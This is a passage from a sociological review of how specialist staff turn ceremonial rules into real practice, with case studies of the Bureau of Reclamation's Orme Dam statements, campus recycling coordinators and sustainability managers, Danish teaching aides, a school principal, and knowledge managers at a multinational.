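The Bureau's impact statements on the Arizona project show how its use of NEPA changed. By 1972 the agency could no longer treat the law as a formality. Courts had rejected federal agencies' argument that they needed no statement for projects Congress had already authorized. Bob Lynch, a Justice Department lawyer who worked on these cases, counted about a hundred reported decisions in the law's first year and a half. In the spring of 1972 he moved to Arizona as environmental counsel to the state's water agency, which wanted the project built. In his *Oral History* (2005) he says his job was to keep the Bureau from "tripping over this new law".

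Lynch thought the Bureau's draft statement was far too thin. He spent about five months, seven days a week, getting information from anyone he could, and the new version went to the Secretary of the Interior with shelves of supporting studies. Nobody sued at first. Environmental groups later sued over one of the canals, but the judge refused to halt the work and they gave up. The statement succeeded as a legal defense, but according to Espeland, it did not mention the Yavapai. The omission may be partly because a separate statement on Orme Dam was to follow. Still, the fear of lawsuits had made the document much longer without getting the Bureau to acknowledge the people who would lose most.

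The Bureau finally considered the Yavapai in its draft statement on Orme Dam, released in May 1976. Outside consultants, who wrote the analysis, reasoned that the Yavapai had survived earlier forced relocations, that their culture therefore had strong "survival elements", and that they would probably survive this relocation too. The argument angered the community, helped opponents of the dam organize, and embarrassed the Bureau, which later withdrew the statement.

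In 1978 the Bureau started over with its largest and most expensive study to date and put the New Guard in charge. Its reasons were partly political, since managers hoped to gain time and find a plan that enough people could accept. But the newcomers designed a real comparison. They developed several alternatives to Orme Dam, consulted the public extensively, and collected information that the Bureau would once have left out because it was hard to measure or counted against a dam.

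In 1981 the Secretary of the Interior, James Watt, surprised many people by rejecting Orme Dam in favor of a plan to raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one elsewhere. Espeland argues that without NEPA's requirement to study alternatives, nobody would have devised this compromise and the Bureau would surely have built Orme Dam. The Bureau gave up a project it had promoted for decades, which is much better evidence of recoupling than a longer report would be.

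### Putting every consequence on one scale

The New Guard's method came from economics and the psychology of decision-making. For each plan, analysts predicted the consequences, rated how good or bad each one was, and gave each kind of consequence a weight according to its importance. They then multiplied the ratings by the weights and added up the results:

total score = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + ...

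In an invented example, a dam scores +5 for flood protection and −2 for forcing people to move, and relocation counts twice as much as flood protection. The dam's total is 5 − 4 = +1, which is higher than the 0 for a plan that changes nothing.

The study used several forms of what sociologists call commensuration, which means measuring different things on a common scale. An economic analysis expressed consequences in dollars, a survey turned people's preferences into numbers, and a "Social Well-Being Account" combined effects as different as fewer floods and the relocation of the Yavapai.

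NEPA told agencies to take account of environmental values that nobody had yet quantified. It did not require a common scale, but many analysts responded by trying to quantify those values. The New Guard, who worked in a hostile agency, had particular reasons to do so. A numerical method helped them show engineers, judges and the public that they had considered the options fairly, and it gave them an area of expertise that the engineers did not control.

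### What the method could not count

The Yavapai objected that their land did not belong on such a scale. Their ancestors had lived and died on it, and many believed they could not remain Yavapai anywhere else. The study's 1981 social assessment gave their attachment to the land a large weight. But however large the weight, a common scale implies that enough flood protection would make up for the loss, and the Yavapai denied that any amount could. When they refused to name a price, some officials thought it was a bargaining tactic.

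The method also left out most of the past, because analysts compared each plan's future effects, and the history of the reservation was the same under every plan. Lynch says that such an analysis starts from the environment as you find it. But for nearly 80 years, the government had refused to help the Yavapai develop their land, or even to let them develop it themselves, because it expected to move them. Supporters of the dam then cited the lack of development as proof that the land was going to waste. President Theodore Roosevelt had also promised the Yavapai that nobody would force them off the reservation. One man asked Espeland, "Where in all these studies do they say 'You shouldn't break a promise?'"

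The community cooperated with the study but did not rely on it. In September 1981 nearly a hundred people, some of them very old, walked 32 miles from the reservation to the state capitol in extreme heat. They presented the march as a reenactment of the winter of 1875, when the army drove about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles to another reservation. The march put their history before the public in a form that the study could not accommodate.

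The New Guard took account of a group that the Bureau used to ignore, which was a large improvement, but they did so on terms that came from their own training. Johnson's central bankers likewise adopted their teachers' blind spots. The Yavapai's criticism did not change the New Guard's method, and Espeland reported in 1994 that the method was more widespread than ever, inside and outside the Bureau.

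### Lawsuits and staff

The lawsuits came first and prompted the hiring. Jonez calls the courts the "ultimate guidance producers". He says the Bureau's work was not good enough to win its early cases, though it lost very few in the end. Going to court also changed some colleagues' minds. Opponents could find experts to expose the flaws in a weak statement, and Jonez found it was not hard to convince staff who had been through this that they should do better next time.

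Taylor's book explains why the staff mattered as well. He studied environmental analysts in two other agencies, the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which also builds dams. In his account, analysts inside an agency gain influence when courts and outside critics can punish a weak analysis. A project manager can ignore a biologist who says only that a dam will harm fish. The manager has a reason to listen if the biologist can add that a judge may stop the project because the environmental impact statement leaves out that harm. The outsiders need the analysts too, because a lawsuit is easier to argue with data from the agency's own files.

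Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) cites Taylor for a less adversarial effect of the law. An agency that has to study fish will hire scientists who probably care about fish, and they bring that view into its internal discussions. Jonez's career provides limited evidence of how much such staff can change without a legal threat. He joined the Bureau in 1966, four years before NEPA, and helped change how it dredged the Colorado River to reduce the damage to wildlife. His regional director supported him, and the Bureau wanted fewer complaints. A biologist with a sympathetic boss could therefore improve how the Bureau carried out a project, but this is a much smaller change than getting it to reconsider a dam.

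The 1972 statement suggests what legal pressure achieved when the Bureau's main aim was to survive a lawsuit. The Bureau seriously compared alternatives to Orme Dam only after 1978, when it faced legal pressure and the New Guard was running the study. This comparison covers only one agency, and other things changed in those years. The 1976 statement had become a scandal, and President Jimmy Carter had tried to cancel some federal water projects in 1977. Still, the comparison fits Taylor's argument that staff and outside critics depend on each other.

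Lynch disagrees that the impact statement affected the outcome. He says the dam was not built because the Yavapai decided not to support it, and he still thinks this was a mistake. He is probably right that their refusal made the dam very hard to build. But Watt also needed another way to store water and control floods, and the New Guard's study gave him one. The newcomers achieved this without replacing the Old Guard, whereas the statisticians at Tilcsik's agency had to wait for their superiors to retire.

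### How durable the change was

Even with courts and environmental staff in place, the Bureau's culture changed slowly. In 1995, High Country News described it as a confederacy of engineers eager to build another dam. Beard, its commissioner at the time, said he had come to make it more environmentally sensitive. He was a longtime critic of the Bureau and may have exaggerated how much work remained, but the work was evidently unfinished 25 years after NEPA.

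Since 2025 the federal government has weakened much of the outside support that gave environmental analysts their influence. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the government-wide rules on impact statements that dated from 1978 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges should defer substantially to an agency's decisions about what a statement covers. That July the Interior Department, which includes the Bureau, rescinded most of its own NEPA regulations and moved many of its procedures into a handbook, which is easier to change. Thousands of the department's employees also left during 2025, many after accepting the administration's offer of several months' pay to resign.

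NEPA still requires impact statements, and the department still employs people who know how to write them. But if Taylor is right, those people will have less influence, because project managers now have less reason to fear that a court will reject a weak analysis. This could happen even in offices that keep all their environmental staff.

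## Recycling coordinators at American colleges

American colleges offer a wider comparison than the Bureau of Reclamation, which was a single agency, because many colleges made much the same commitment to recycling but staffed it in different ways. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, students connected to the environmental movement pressed colleges to reduce their waste, and many colleges responded with a recycling program. Some created a full-time post and gave it to an environmental activist, often a former student campaigner. Others added recycling to the duties of someone who already worked in facilities management, the department that maintains the buildings and takes out the trash.

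### Activists or existing staff

During fieldwork, the sociologist Michael Lounsbury noticed that some colleges had a full-time recycling coordinator while others added the work to an existing job. He then surveyed a larger group of colleges to explain the difference. Of the 153 colleges in the sample, 36 had full-time coordinators and 117 had part-time ones. In *Institutional sources of practice variation* (2001), he describes the part-time programs as more minimal and the people who ran them as more ambivalent about ecology than the activists were.

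The Student Environmental Action Coalition, a national organization that supported campus environmental groups, was an important influence on a college's choice. Schneiberg and Lounsbury (2017) explain in *Social Movements and the Dynamics of Institutions and Organizations* that it built networks between campuses and gave students standard arguments for recycling and facts about programs at other colleges, which they could present to skeptical administrators. Activists were also more likely to get a full program at larger colleges with more money, at selective colleges with a history of activism, and at universities that taught environmental majors, where they could find allies.

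The same conditions make it hard to tell what the activists contributed. A rich university with an environmental studies department and well-organized students would probably have recycled more than a small college, whoever ran the program. The students who had won the full-time post were also still around to see what the college did with it. Lounsbury set out to explain why colleges staffed their programs differently, not to test whether the staffing changed the results.

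There is some evidence that full-time and part-time coordinators behaved differently. In 1995 coordinators set up an online forum to ask one another for advice. Of the 36 colleges with full-time coordinators, 33 had someone on the forum, compared with 43 of the 117 with part-timers. Full-timers posted about three times as often, but the part-timers who joined stayed active for almost as long, 2.9 years on average against 3.3. Some of the difference in posting must be because full-timers had more time to write about recycling. The figures measure contact with colleagues elsewhere, which may have little to do with how much paper a college kept out of the landfill.

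### Learning the trash business

The forum later gave researchers an unusually long record of what happens to activists in official positions. Grace Augustine of the University of Bath, working with Leanne Hedberg, Tae-Ung Choi and Lounsbury, collected 31,887 messages that 1,165 people at 445 institutions had posted between 1995 and 2020. They also interviewed six veteran coordinators with a combined 141 years of experience. Augustine told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the messages were everyday conversations from a time when people talked very freely online. Because the messages were written as events happened, they also avoid the hindsight that may have affected Tilcsik's interviews.

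The messages ran to more than 9,000 pages, so the team hand-coded a sample and trained a text classifier to filter out messages that dealt only with operations. This left 5,245 messages for close reading. The choice was sensible, but much of the coordinators' daily correspondence was about bins, so the researchers' account gives more weight to hopes and frustrations than the coordinators did in their messages.

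Augustine and colleagues describe three tensions between what coordinators wanted and what their jobs allowed. The earliest is what the researchers call "mission practice". Coordinators wanted recycling to become an ordinary part of running a college but had no established way to do it. They disagreed about what to collect, who should sort it, and even what counted as garbage in a waste audit. After a discussion in 1997, one coordinator reported that people's definitions of a successful program ranged from "one that keeps my boss happy" to "a component of a sustainable society".

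The work was also more technical than many had expected. Former student campaigners had to choose trucks, negotiate hauling contracts and find buyers for old mattresses and batteries. They argued for years about whether paper towels were worse for the environment than electric hand dryers. In the forum's first year, 88% of conversations were mainly about operations.

Coordinators dealt with this by becoming experts in waste and attaching recycling to the existing trash system. A former activist complained that administrators would pay any trash bill but treated recycling as an extra cost that somebody had to justify. Sharing the trash department's budget and staff would avoid that argument. Another coordinator advised colleagues to add "and recycling" wherever "trash" appeared in their college's job descriptions, so that whoever removed one would have to remove the other.

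In this way, a commitment can become binding without anyone's beliefs changing. Once recycling is in the job description, a groundskeeper who thinks it's pointless still has to collect the bottles. Unlike Tilcsik's statisticians, a recycling coordinator could accomplish a lot without a senior post by rewriting the duties of people much lower in the hierarchy.

The national recycling movement made a similar bargain. According to Schneiberg and Lounsbury, eco-activists had organized thousands of nonprofit drop-off centers as part of a project to rebuild communities and make them less dependent on big corporations. The centers had trouble finding outlets for their materials. Recycling spread after activists formed ties with waste companies and presented it as a profitable service that could exist alongside landfills and incinerators. The activists got far more recycling than before, but lost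 much of the challenge to capitalism.

### Saying different things to different people

By the early 2000s, many coordinators thought running a good collection service wasn't enough. They wanted people to know why they were recycling and to see it as part of protecting the environment, an aim the researchers call "mission ethos". One wrote that having workers sort a college's trash behind the scenes might be effective, but it wouldn't be a success for an institution that was supposed to educate people.

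Colleges had mostly hired recycling coordinators to keep material out of landfills. One job description that circulated on the forum listed many operational duties and put raising awareness under "marginal" functions. One coordinator asked for figures proving that education increased recycling rates, because the administration wanted evidence. A colleague replied that it seemed odd to have to justify education at a university.

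The coordinators' solution was to describe the work differently to administrators and students. They told administrators how much money recycling would save in landfill fees, and advised one another to do the same, since talk about the environment made some administrators uncomfortable. They talked to students about the environmental crisis and what each person could do about it. They also organized Earth Day events, gave training sessions and advised student clubs.

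Both descriptions could be true, and people in most jobs emphasize what their boss cares about, so this wasn't necessarily manipulative. But it caused a problem later, because an administrator who has heard for ten years that recycling saves money will reasonably expect the recycling coordinator's next proposal to save money too.

### How the coordinators were passed over

From about 2004, coordinators increasingly wanted to work on energy, food, transport and green building, as the environmental movement turned from waste to climate change. The researchers call this "mission expansion". Many coordinators knew a lot about these subjects. One described how their campus was turning used cooking oil into fuel for its shuttle buses. In 2005 the organizer of RecycleMania, a national contest between colleges, predicted that it might soon become "SustainoMania".

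But their earlier solutions now counted against them. They had made themselves experts in waste, so administrators saw them as waste people (one coordinator said "eco-janitors"). They had also promised savings, and a composting program or a contract for local food might cost money for years. Some therefore worked through others, starting campus committees, training students to promote energy saving in dormitories, and persuading purchasing departments to buy recycled paper. One coordinator tried to ban bottled water at meetings and failed, while others got results by going directly to the caterers or by mobilizing students. A conference session advised coordinators to know when to be invisible, and especially not to be seen as the source of student pressure.

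Colleges began to create the post of sustainability manager but rarely gave it to the recycling coordinator. The team checked a sister forum used mainly by sustainability managers and found that only 7% had been recycling coordinators. The man who had predicted "SustainoMania" asked his vice president why nobody had told him about the new position. The vice president answered that he wanted to make sure the trash kept getting picked up, and that greenhouse gas inventories were becoming a specialized field. Another coordinator had helped establish a sustainability office but could not move into it herself.

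### Recycling continued without them

By 2021 only 16 of the 153 colleges in Lounsbury's original sample still had anyone in a recycling post, even part-time. The researchers checked the colleges' websites and emailed the ones they were unsure about, so the decline of the occupation seems well established. Messages on the forum also fell, from 1,752 in 2010 to 68 in 2020, though that alone could mean people had moved their conversations elsewhere.

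Recycling outlasted the coordinators hired to establish it, which is fairly strong evidence of recoupling. It had become part of custodians' contracts and other people's routines. The National Recycling Coalition's *Campus Council* says that most American colleges have recycling operations on campus. The RecycleMania contest grew from two colleges in 2001 to 630 in 2011. Participation then fell, which Augustine and colleagues attribute partly to the loss of coordinators and partly to recycling no longer needing a contest to support it. Specialists still had some role, though, because sustainability managers often took over responsibility for recycling.

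Andrew Hoffman, a professor of sustainable enterprise at the University of Michigan, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the end of the occupation could be a sign of progress. Sustainability professionals have long said that if they succeed, they will work themselves out of a job. This is true of recycling itself, but it is less comforting for the coordinators. One had thought it was her own fault that she failed to advance, and she teared up when an interviewer told her that the same had happened to many others. Hoffman's view also leaves out what the colleges may have lost. A line in a custodian's contract preserves an existing commitment, but an activist who stays in an official post can push for new ones.

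Augustine and colleagues think the coordinators helped colleges commit to sustainability later, by educating students and starting the committees that pushed for it. Much of their evidence is coordinators' own accounts of their influence. Augustine says sustainability managers now tell her they owe the coordinators a great deal, which supports this view, but students were also campaigning for sustainability. Nobody has compared colleges that had an energetic recycling coordinator with otherwise similar colleges that didn't.

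The evidence is also mostly about whether colleges recycled, and there is little on whether they produced less waste or did less damage to the environment. Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends could easily appear here, since a college can collect bottles diligently and still buy more of them every year. Several coordinators worried about something like this and saw recycling as only the beginning of what a college should do.

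Recycling was also an easy case. It was popular with students, it could reduce landfill fees, and it didn't interfere with teaching, research or admissions. Administrators sometimes begrudged the cost, but recycling didn't take power away from deans. Because few people had a strong reason to resist it, the activists' success is weak evidence that activists could enforce a rule that threatened an organization's main business.

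### Why sustainability managers kept their distance from activists

Students and environmental organizations had also campaigned for the sustainability managers' posts. Dartmouth College and Oregon State University were the first colleges to hire for them, in 2004, and by 2016 American and Canadian colleges had about 2,000 sustainability professionals. Augustine (2021), in *We're Not Like Those Crazy Hippies*, examined how the managers decided what their job was. She interviewed 29 of them, spent 50 hours observing one at work, and read 1,347 comments managers had made on drafts of a rating system.

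None of the 29 had been deeply involved in the campus sustainability movement, though most said they felt part of it. In an earlier dissertation, *From Movements to Managers*, Augustine (2019) found that among people involved early in campus sustainability, those with a movement background were more likely than others to become managers, but that this advantage shrank as the post became more established. In healthcare, a movement background made no difference. The campus findings are compatible because "movement background" is a broader category than campus campaigning. Together they suggest that organizations have less reason to hire activists once a job has become respectable and other applicants want it.

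The movement wanted colleges to address social justice and economic equality as well as the environment, but the new managers had no list of tasks. "When I started, no one knew what they were doing," one told Augustine. So they wrote a list together, as a rating system called STARS (the Sustainability Tracking, Assessment and Rating System). The first draft, in 2007, followed the movement's wishes closely and included fair pay for men and women, benefits for employees' same-sex partners, and openness about how a college invested its money. The managers had removed much of this by the time they finished the first working version in 2009.

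| Area of work | Tasks proposed | Tasks cut | Share cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility and community engagement | 32 | 20 | 63% |
| Education and research | 31 | 8 | 26% |
| Operations | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Governance and finance | 23 | 4 | 17% |

The managers who wanted these cuts gave two main reasons. Some thought the social tasks looked political and would make trustees or local communities suspicious of the whole program. One warned that people would dismiss its supporters as "do-gooders" or "tree huggers". Others objected that the tasks rested on values and were hard to measure, unlike energy use or building standards. Augustine calls the result jurisdictional drift, meaning that the tasks an occupation claims move away from the purpose outsiders wanted it to serve. Frank Dobbin found something similar among personnel managers in American companies.

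In interviews, many managers stressed that they were not activists. One described activists as people who work very hard and rarely accomplish anything, and said she would rather be like water on a rock, dripping quietly until it breaks. Another said that managers could be influential only if they avoided any appearance of advocacy.

### Loss of purpose or the price of influence

The managers' own explanation deserves to be taken seriously, because they had little formal authority. As one put it, "We exist at the will of the institution." A manager who annoyed the president over contractors' wages might have had less success getting changes to the heating system. The narrower version of STARS also spread to more than 400 colleges and universities by 2016. One commenter had warned that community colleges might stay away if the system contained political requirements.

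It isn't clear, however, that the managers gained anything by giving up the social tasks. Augustine found that they were mainly responding to reactions they expected. The comments contain no real examples of a trustee objecting or of another department defending its territory. The managers gave up the tasks before anyone made them, and they did it through a common standard, so there was no obvious group of colleges that kept the original list and could show what would have happened. Because they censored themselves so early, they would have trouble finding out whether they had judged their employers correctly or been too cautious.

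Some managers may have thought that same-sex partner benefits were a good cause that didn't belong in a sustainability rating, a possibility Augustine's account gives less attention. One commenter called the social issues important but denied that they were sustainability issues. If that was a sincere opinion, the managers had not lost their purpose, because they had never fully shared the movement's idea of it. It is hard to tell this opinion from fear of seeming political using only comments on a draft, since either could lead a manager to recommend the same cut.

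Managers' responses to the fossil fuel divestment campaign suggest that many still held the movement's beliefs. A few years after the managers finished STARS, students began demanding that colleges sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Managers told Augustine that this was outside their job, and one had removed language on the subject from a college plan because a supervisor didn't want it there. But several were helping in secret. The manager Augustine observed said at first that he would take no position. Over the next few months, he arranged the money and student support for the campaign's best-known public figure to speak on campus, then sat in the back row while students in "Divest" shirts introduced the speaker. Another manager closed his office door before telling her how he had influenced the debate.

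So the managers' beliefs had changed less than their official work. Judging by this one issue, though, they acted on those beliefs only when outsiders renewed the pressure. Nobody organized a similar new campaign for most of the other tasks they had cut, such as college affordability, and Augustine found that the managers did not resume those tasks, even covertly. People who had wanted colleges to treat low-paid workers better as part of sustainability got much the same result as if the managers had stopped caring.

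The posts may have weakened that outside pressure. Managers told Augustine that student protest had declined once colleges had sustainability offices, and one said that the spread of these positions was "taking the teeth out of the activism". Some former protesters might now be working in the office. Taylor's analysts needed outside critics, and a college that hires someone in response to a protest may lose those critics. Some managers seem to have understood this. They privately encouraged students to campaign. One told a class that together they could achieve far more than she ever would, then asked them not to repeat it.

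## How existing staff receive newcomers: schools and a multinational

The sustainability managers at American colleges gave up tasks to avoid objections they expected but seldom heard. Researchers in Denmark measured how existing staff actually react to newcomers by adding people to schools at random and asking the teachers what they thought of their new colleagues.

### Teaching aides in Danish schools

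Andersen and Moynihan (2018), in *How Do Socially Distinctive Newcomers Fare?*, compared schools that were randomly assigned to receive a new co-teacher with the same educational background as the existing staff, one with a different background, or, in the control group, no co-teacher. Random assignment removes a problem in the studies of budget officers, environmental staff and recycling coordinators. The organizations in those studies chose whom to hire, so an organization that was already changing might have hired different people for that reason.

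*Implementation and evaluation of education policy* (Nielsen, 2016) appears to describe the same trial, which covered 105 public schools and 5,213 sixth-grade pupils in the 2012/13 school year. About $25,000 per class paid for either a qualified teacher for at least 10.5 lessons a week or an assistant without a teaching degree for at least 14.5 lessons. The assistants included social educators and college students.

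Both kinds of newcomer led teams to reflect more on their work than the control group did, for example by discussing what pupils were learning and evaluating how they taught. So the reflection did not depend on an unusual background. Perhaps any new colleague has this effect, because a team has to explain its habits to someone who doesn't know them.

Andersen and Moynihan report that existing teachers were less accepting of newcomers with a different educational background and considered them less competent and less cooperative.

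Test scores give little support to the low opinion of the aides' competence. *The Effect of Teacher's Aides in the Classroom* (Andersen, Beuchert and colleagues, 2020) found that aides with and without a teaching degree both raised scores, and that the gains lasted for disadvantaged pupils. In Nielsen's figures, reading scores rose by 0.086 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread) with a qualified co-teacher and by 0.131 with an assistant. The difference could be due to chance. Neither kind of aide had a clear effect on math.

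The teachers may still have had some grounds for their view. The assistants worked 20.7 lessons a week with a class and the qualified co-teachers 11.6, so each lesson with an assistant added less to reading scores (0.63% of a standard deviation, against 0.74%). But the gap is small and has no obvious bearing on whether the assistants were cooperative.

It is unclear how far the result applies to specialists such as the Bureau of Reclamation's biologists, who were fully qualified in another field. The assistants lacked the qualification that teachers normally need, so teachers may have been reacting to a lower qualification more than to a different one. They may also have been protecting their jobs, since schools could get more hours from an assistant than from a teacher for the same money. Andersen and Moynihan note that unions may see employees with different backgrounds as a threat, and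 that education is one of the visible criteria for distributing professional status and power.

In other ways these newcomers had an easy start. They were extra help, the Ministry of Education paid for them, and they had no unpopular rule to enforce. A specialist whose job is to stop colleagues from doing something should probably expect a cooler welcome, which could also affect the specialist's career. Tilcsik's statisticians gained power by being promoted, and a newcomer whom colleagues consider less competent is less likely to be promoted, even if the work is good.

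Andersen and Moynihan suggest that managers explain to existing staff why different backgrounds are useful. The advice is sensible, but their experiment compared types of newcomer, not ways of introducing them, so it can't show how much an explanation would help.

### A principal who could enforce the rules

Unlike a teaching aide, a principal can tell teachers how to run their lessons. For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school where a new principal had begun to enforce accountability policies, which hold teachers responsible for what pupils learn and for following official standards. Previously, the school had accepted accountability on paper but let teachers run their classrooms largely as they thought best, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

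The new principal put the policy into practice by supervising classroom work closely, without waiting for anyone to retire. Teachers lost much of their autonomy and their shared understanding of what the job involved. Before, they knew roughly what colleagues and the principal expected, and could assume that an experienced teacher's judgment would stand. Once the principal started checking, they could no longer be sure that what they had always considered good teaching still counted as such. Hallett uses the term "epistemic distress" for what the teachers called "turmoil".

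The turmoil affected what the reform meant to the staff who had to carry it out. Accountability is supposed to be an impersonal check on whether a school is doing its job, but teachers at this school came to associate it with one principal. They organized against her and came to remember the old arrangement as better. The policy had reached the classroom, but many of the staff were fighting it. Carrigan quotes Hallett and Marc Ventresca's earlier argument that people's interactions give institutions their "local force and significance". By this argument, the same written policy can have a different meaning and effect in a school where people trust the person enforcing it.

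The principals in Duncan and Everitt's study helped teachers stage their formal evaluations to spare them stress. Hallett's study of a school suggests that the principals were right to expect stress, but they may still have been wrong to avoid it. Some of the teachers' old freedom may have been bad for pupils, and a reform may change little if it upsets nobody.

Hallett studied one school, so it is hard to tell how much of the turmoil came from accountability itself rather than from how this principal imposed it. The principal also differed from Tilcsik's statisticians, who had to work their way up. The principal could change the school because of the authority of the post, and may not have needed a different professional background.

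### Knowledge managers with little support

Studies of recoupling tend to start with an organization where it happened and look for the people responsible. This can make newcomers seem more effective than they usually are, because organizations where similar people achieved nothing get less attention. *Microfoundations of decoupling* (Vo, Culié and Mounoud, 2016) describes one such failure, among knowledge managers in a multinational with 200 plants and 40,000 employees. One of the researchers spent a day there every two weeks from 2004 to 2008, so they saw the program fail as it happened.

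Knowledge management means collecting what employees know, such as procedures and good solutions to common problems, so that colleagues elsewhere can use it. The company adopted it in 2002, soon after an acquisition had doubled its size. It wanted to assure financial analysts that it could handle the transition. A prestigious consulting firm recommended knowledge management, which was then very popular among multinationals. Top managers told employees that it was strategically important, but they also wanted it to be cheap and to change the company as little as possible.

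The company appointed a chief knowledge officer and created 14 posts for knowledge managers, many of them part-time. Seven of the managers worked on the Technical Portal, a website where experts were supposed to deposit documents for engineers and plant technicians. The other seven worked on the Community Portal, a similar site for non-technical staff. None of the 14 managers had authority over the people whose knowledge they were supposed to collect, and few employees used the portals. In 2006 top management abolished the chief knowledge officer's post, made cost saving and security the new priorities, and stopped mentioning knowledge management in internal communications. The knowledge managers kept their posts and the portals stayed online.

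In 2008 the researcher interviewed at length the seven managers most committed to the program. Some of the other managers had been told not to spend too much time on it. All seven interviewees found the job stressful. Vo and colleagues sorted them into four groups by how they saw their role and whether they did the job as their bosses had prescribed.

Alex and Tom (all the names are pseudonyms) were "missionaries", who believed in the program and tried to carry it out exactly as written. Tom went from plant to plant giving training sessions, and Alex kept going to meetings to ask technical experts for documents. They made excuses for their uninterested bosses and colleagues and doubted themselves instead. Alex wondered how a young man with three years at the company could work with experts who had been there for 25. He had a nervous breakdown and spent time in hospital. Both men eventually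 quit.

Carol and Helen, the "opportunists", also wanted to make the program work, partly to advance their careers. They realized that because top management had adopted it for show, they could do the job however they liked, and they turned it into marketing. They found out what plant staff needed, adapted the Community Portal to suit them, and advertised it. Visits went up and their bosses were pleased. Helen said she felt important and respected. But neither of them could tell whether employees were sharing more knowledge.

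Mary and Kathy were "escapees". They resented having a merely decorative role and used the same freedom to spend as little time as possible on the job, but this did not make them happy. Mary said, with a sarcastic laugh, that she would now say only nice things about knowledge management.

Christina, the one "servant", also knew that her post was for show, but she kept doing roughly what her managers had asked. She took whatever documents the experts had time to provide and emailed plant staff about updates without worrying whether anyone read them. She told the researcher that the program was "only for decoration" but that this did not demotivate her.

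Carol and Helen may have succeeded because they had the easier job, rather than because of their approach. Both worked on the Community Portal, where ordinary staff supplied the documents as well as read them. The other five worked on the Technical Portal and depended on busy experts. With seven people at one company, the effect of the approach can't be separated from the effect of the portal. Carol and Helen's success also consisted mostly of visits to a website, whereas the company's stated goal was to perform better by sharing knowledge.

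None of the seven changed how the company did its core work, and Vo and colleagues argue that all of them helped to maintain the façade. This seems right even for the missionaries, since the company could cite a training session as evidence that it had a program. The rising number of visits to the Community Portal must have been even more useful as evidence. Alex and Tom, who had tried hardest to make the program real, quit, as Schneider's theory about people who don't fit would predict.

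Differences from the budget agency help explain the failure. The agency had to keep calculating its formula even while officers overrode the results, whereas the multinational's plants could ignore the portals and carry on as usual. The statisticians also worked close together and had senior posts to move into, while the knowledge managers were scattered across several continents and, after 2006, had no senior post in their own field.

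They may also have lacked the statisticians' shared training. The company hired some people for these posts and assigned others to them, and several managers felt they lacked the skills for the job. So the case is better evidence about weak posts than about what outside specialists can do.

### Authority and acceptance

The newcomers in these three studies differed in how much power they had and how well their colleagues received them.

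| | Danish schools | Hallett's school | The multinational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | None over the teachers | Formal authority over the whole staff | None over experts or plant staff |
| Numbers | An aide added to a class | One principal | 14 managers for 40,000 employees |
| Acceptance | Lower for aides without a teaching degree | Teachers organized against the principal | Mostly indifference |
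| Support from above | The ministry paid for the aides | Official policy called for accountability | Weak, and weaker after 2006 |
| Result | More reflection, but no rule to enforce | The policy governed classroom work, amid turmoil | Practice hardly changed |

Hallett's principal achieved more than the 14 knowledge managers did, so large numbers are not always necessary. This is partly because a principal can visit every classroom in a building, while 14 people can't visit 200 plants very often. But authority also matters, even for specialists who manage nobody. *Power to the outsiders* (2020) reports that hiring highly skilled non-managers from outside predicted more novel innovations when they had more authority to make decisions. It concludes that firms should not expect to benefit from outside hires without giving them that authority.

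But authority did not make the teachers accept the policy. A principal who enforces a rule against the staff's wishes has to keep checking, and the old habits may return if the checking stops or a more relaxed successor arrives. Tilcsik's statisticians were in a safer position because many of their colleagues also believed in the formula.

Carol and Helen had the opposite problem. They won acceptance by offering people something useful and not pressing them to change how they worked, but their program stayed at the edge of the company's business. The recycling coordinators gained support in a similar way, by promising savings, but they got people to recycle because they wrote it into other people's duties. Vo and colleagues mention a study by Spillane, Parise and Sherer (2011) in which the leaders of four public elementary schools similarly used organizational routines to connect policy with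 classroom work. Someone with authority still has to set up a routine, but after that it may depend less on what staff think of any one newcomer.

### A simulation of learning from new hires

The teachers' anger and the experts' indifference suggest that people's feelings and interests may lead organizations to resist newcomers. *When do firms learn by hiring?* (Pham, Rios and Workiewicz, 2026) uses a computer model to show that resistance can also arise without either. In the model, employees learn from their firm's established approach, and that approach changes as the firm learns from its employees. New hires bring different knowledge, and the researchers track how quickly the firm absorbs it.

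Firms in the model differ in internal fit, meaning how well the parts of their approach support one another, and in external fit, meaning how well the approach works in their environment. *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge*, a summary from Esade, the business school where Pham works, gives the example of a restaurant whose kitchen and waiters work together smoothly but which fails to respond to what customers want. The restaurant has high internal fit and low external fit.

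The main result is that firms with lower internal fit absorbed new knowledge faster, even among firms that started with the same external fit. When practices support one another, employees find it harder to give one up, and they keep pulling the firm back to its old approach. Suppose a new chef joins the well-run restaurant and wants to cook every dish to order. Even if the chef's idea is good, it will make the evening worse at first, because the waiters' timing, the size of the kitchen and the number of bookings all suit food prepared in advance.

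In complex environments, a struggling firm that hires aggressively may learn less effectively because the new employees give conflicting advice. A company that hires an auditor, a lawyer and a scientist to fix the same problem may get three incompatible plans. Tilcsik's case does not contradict this, because the statisticians all recommended the same formula.

The model also produces long periods without visible change, followed by sudden shifts. As Esade explains, employees may gradually give up their old knowledge while the firm's official approach stays much the same, until the firm reaches a tipping point. Retirements explain the budget agency's change well, but some of the remaining incumbents may also have been gradually changing their minds, and a long standstill followed by rapid change is not in itself evidence that power has changed hands.

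A company could use the possibility of hidden learning to excuse any failure, since it can always say that its staff are about to change. One check is to look at what individual employees do, as well as the official approach. At the multinational, use of the portals stayed very low throughout the four years of fieldwork. Kathy complained that experienced staff had gone 20 years without using such a system and would not start now. That looks much more like indifference than gradual unlearning.

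Pham and colleagues deliberately left organizational structure, incentives and power out of their model, although these largely explain what happened to the knowledge managers. The model also concerns firms that hire people who know how to do the work better. As a firm's performance improves, it meets fewer people who can teach it anything. But following a ceremonial rule may make an organization's results worse, at least by the measures its managers care about. If it does, staff would not pick up the rule by copying what works, and somebody with authority would have to insist on it.

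## Personnel and diversity managers in American companies

Research on American employers is the largest body of evidence on whether putting someone in charge of a rule changes what an organization does. It is also the source of the strongest objection to relying on specialists, which is that they may close the gap between a rule and ordinary practice by changing what the rule means.

### A law that did not define discrimination

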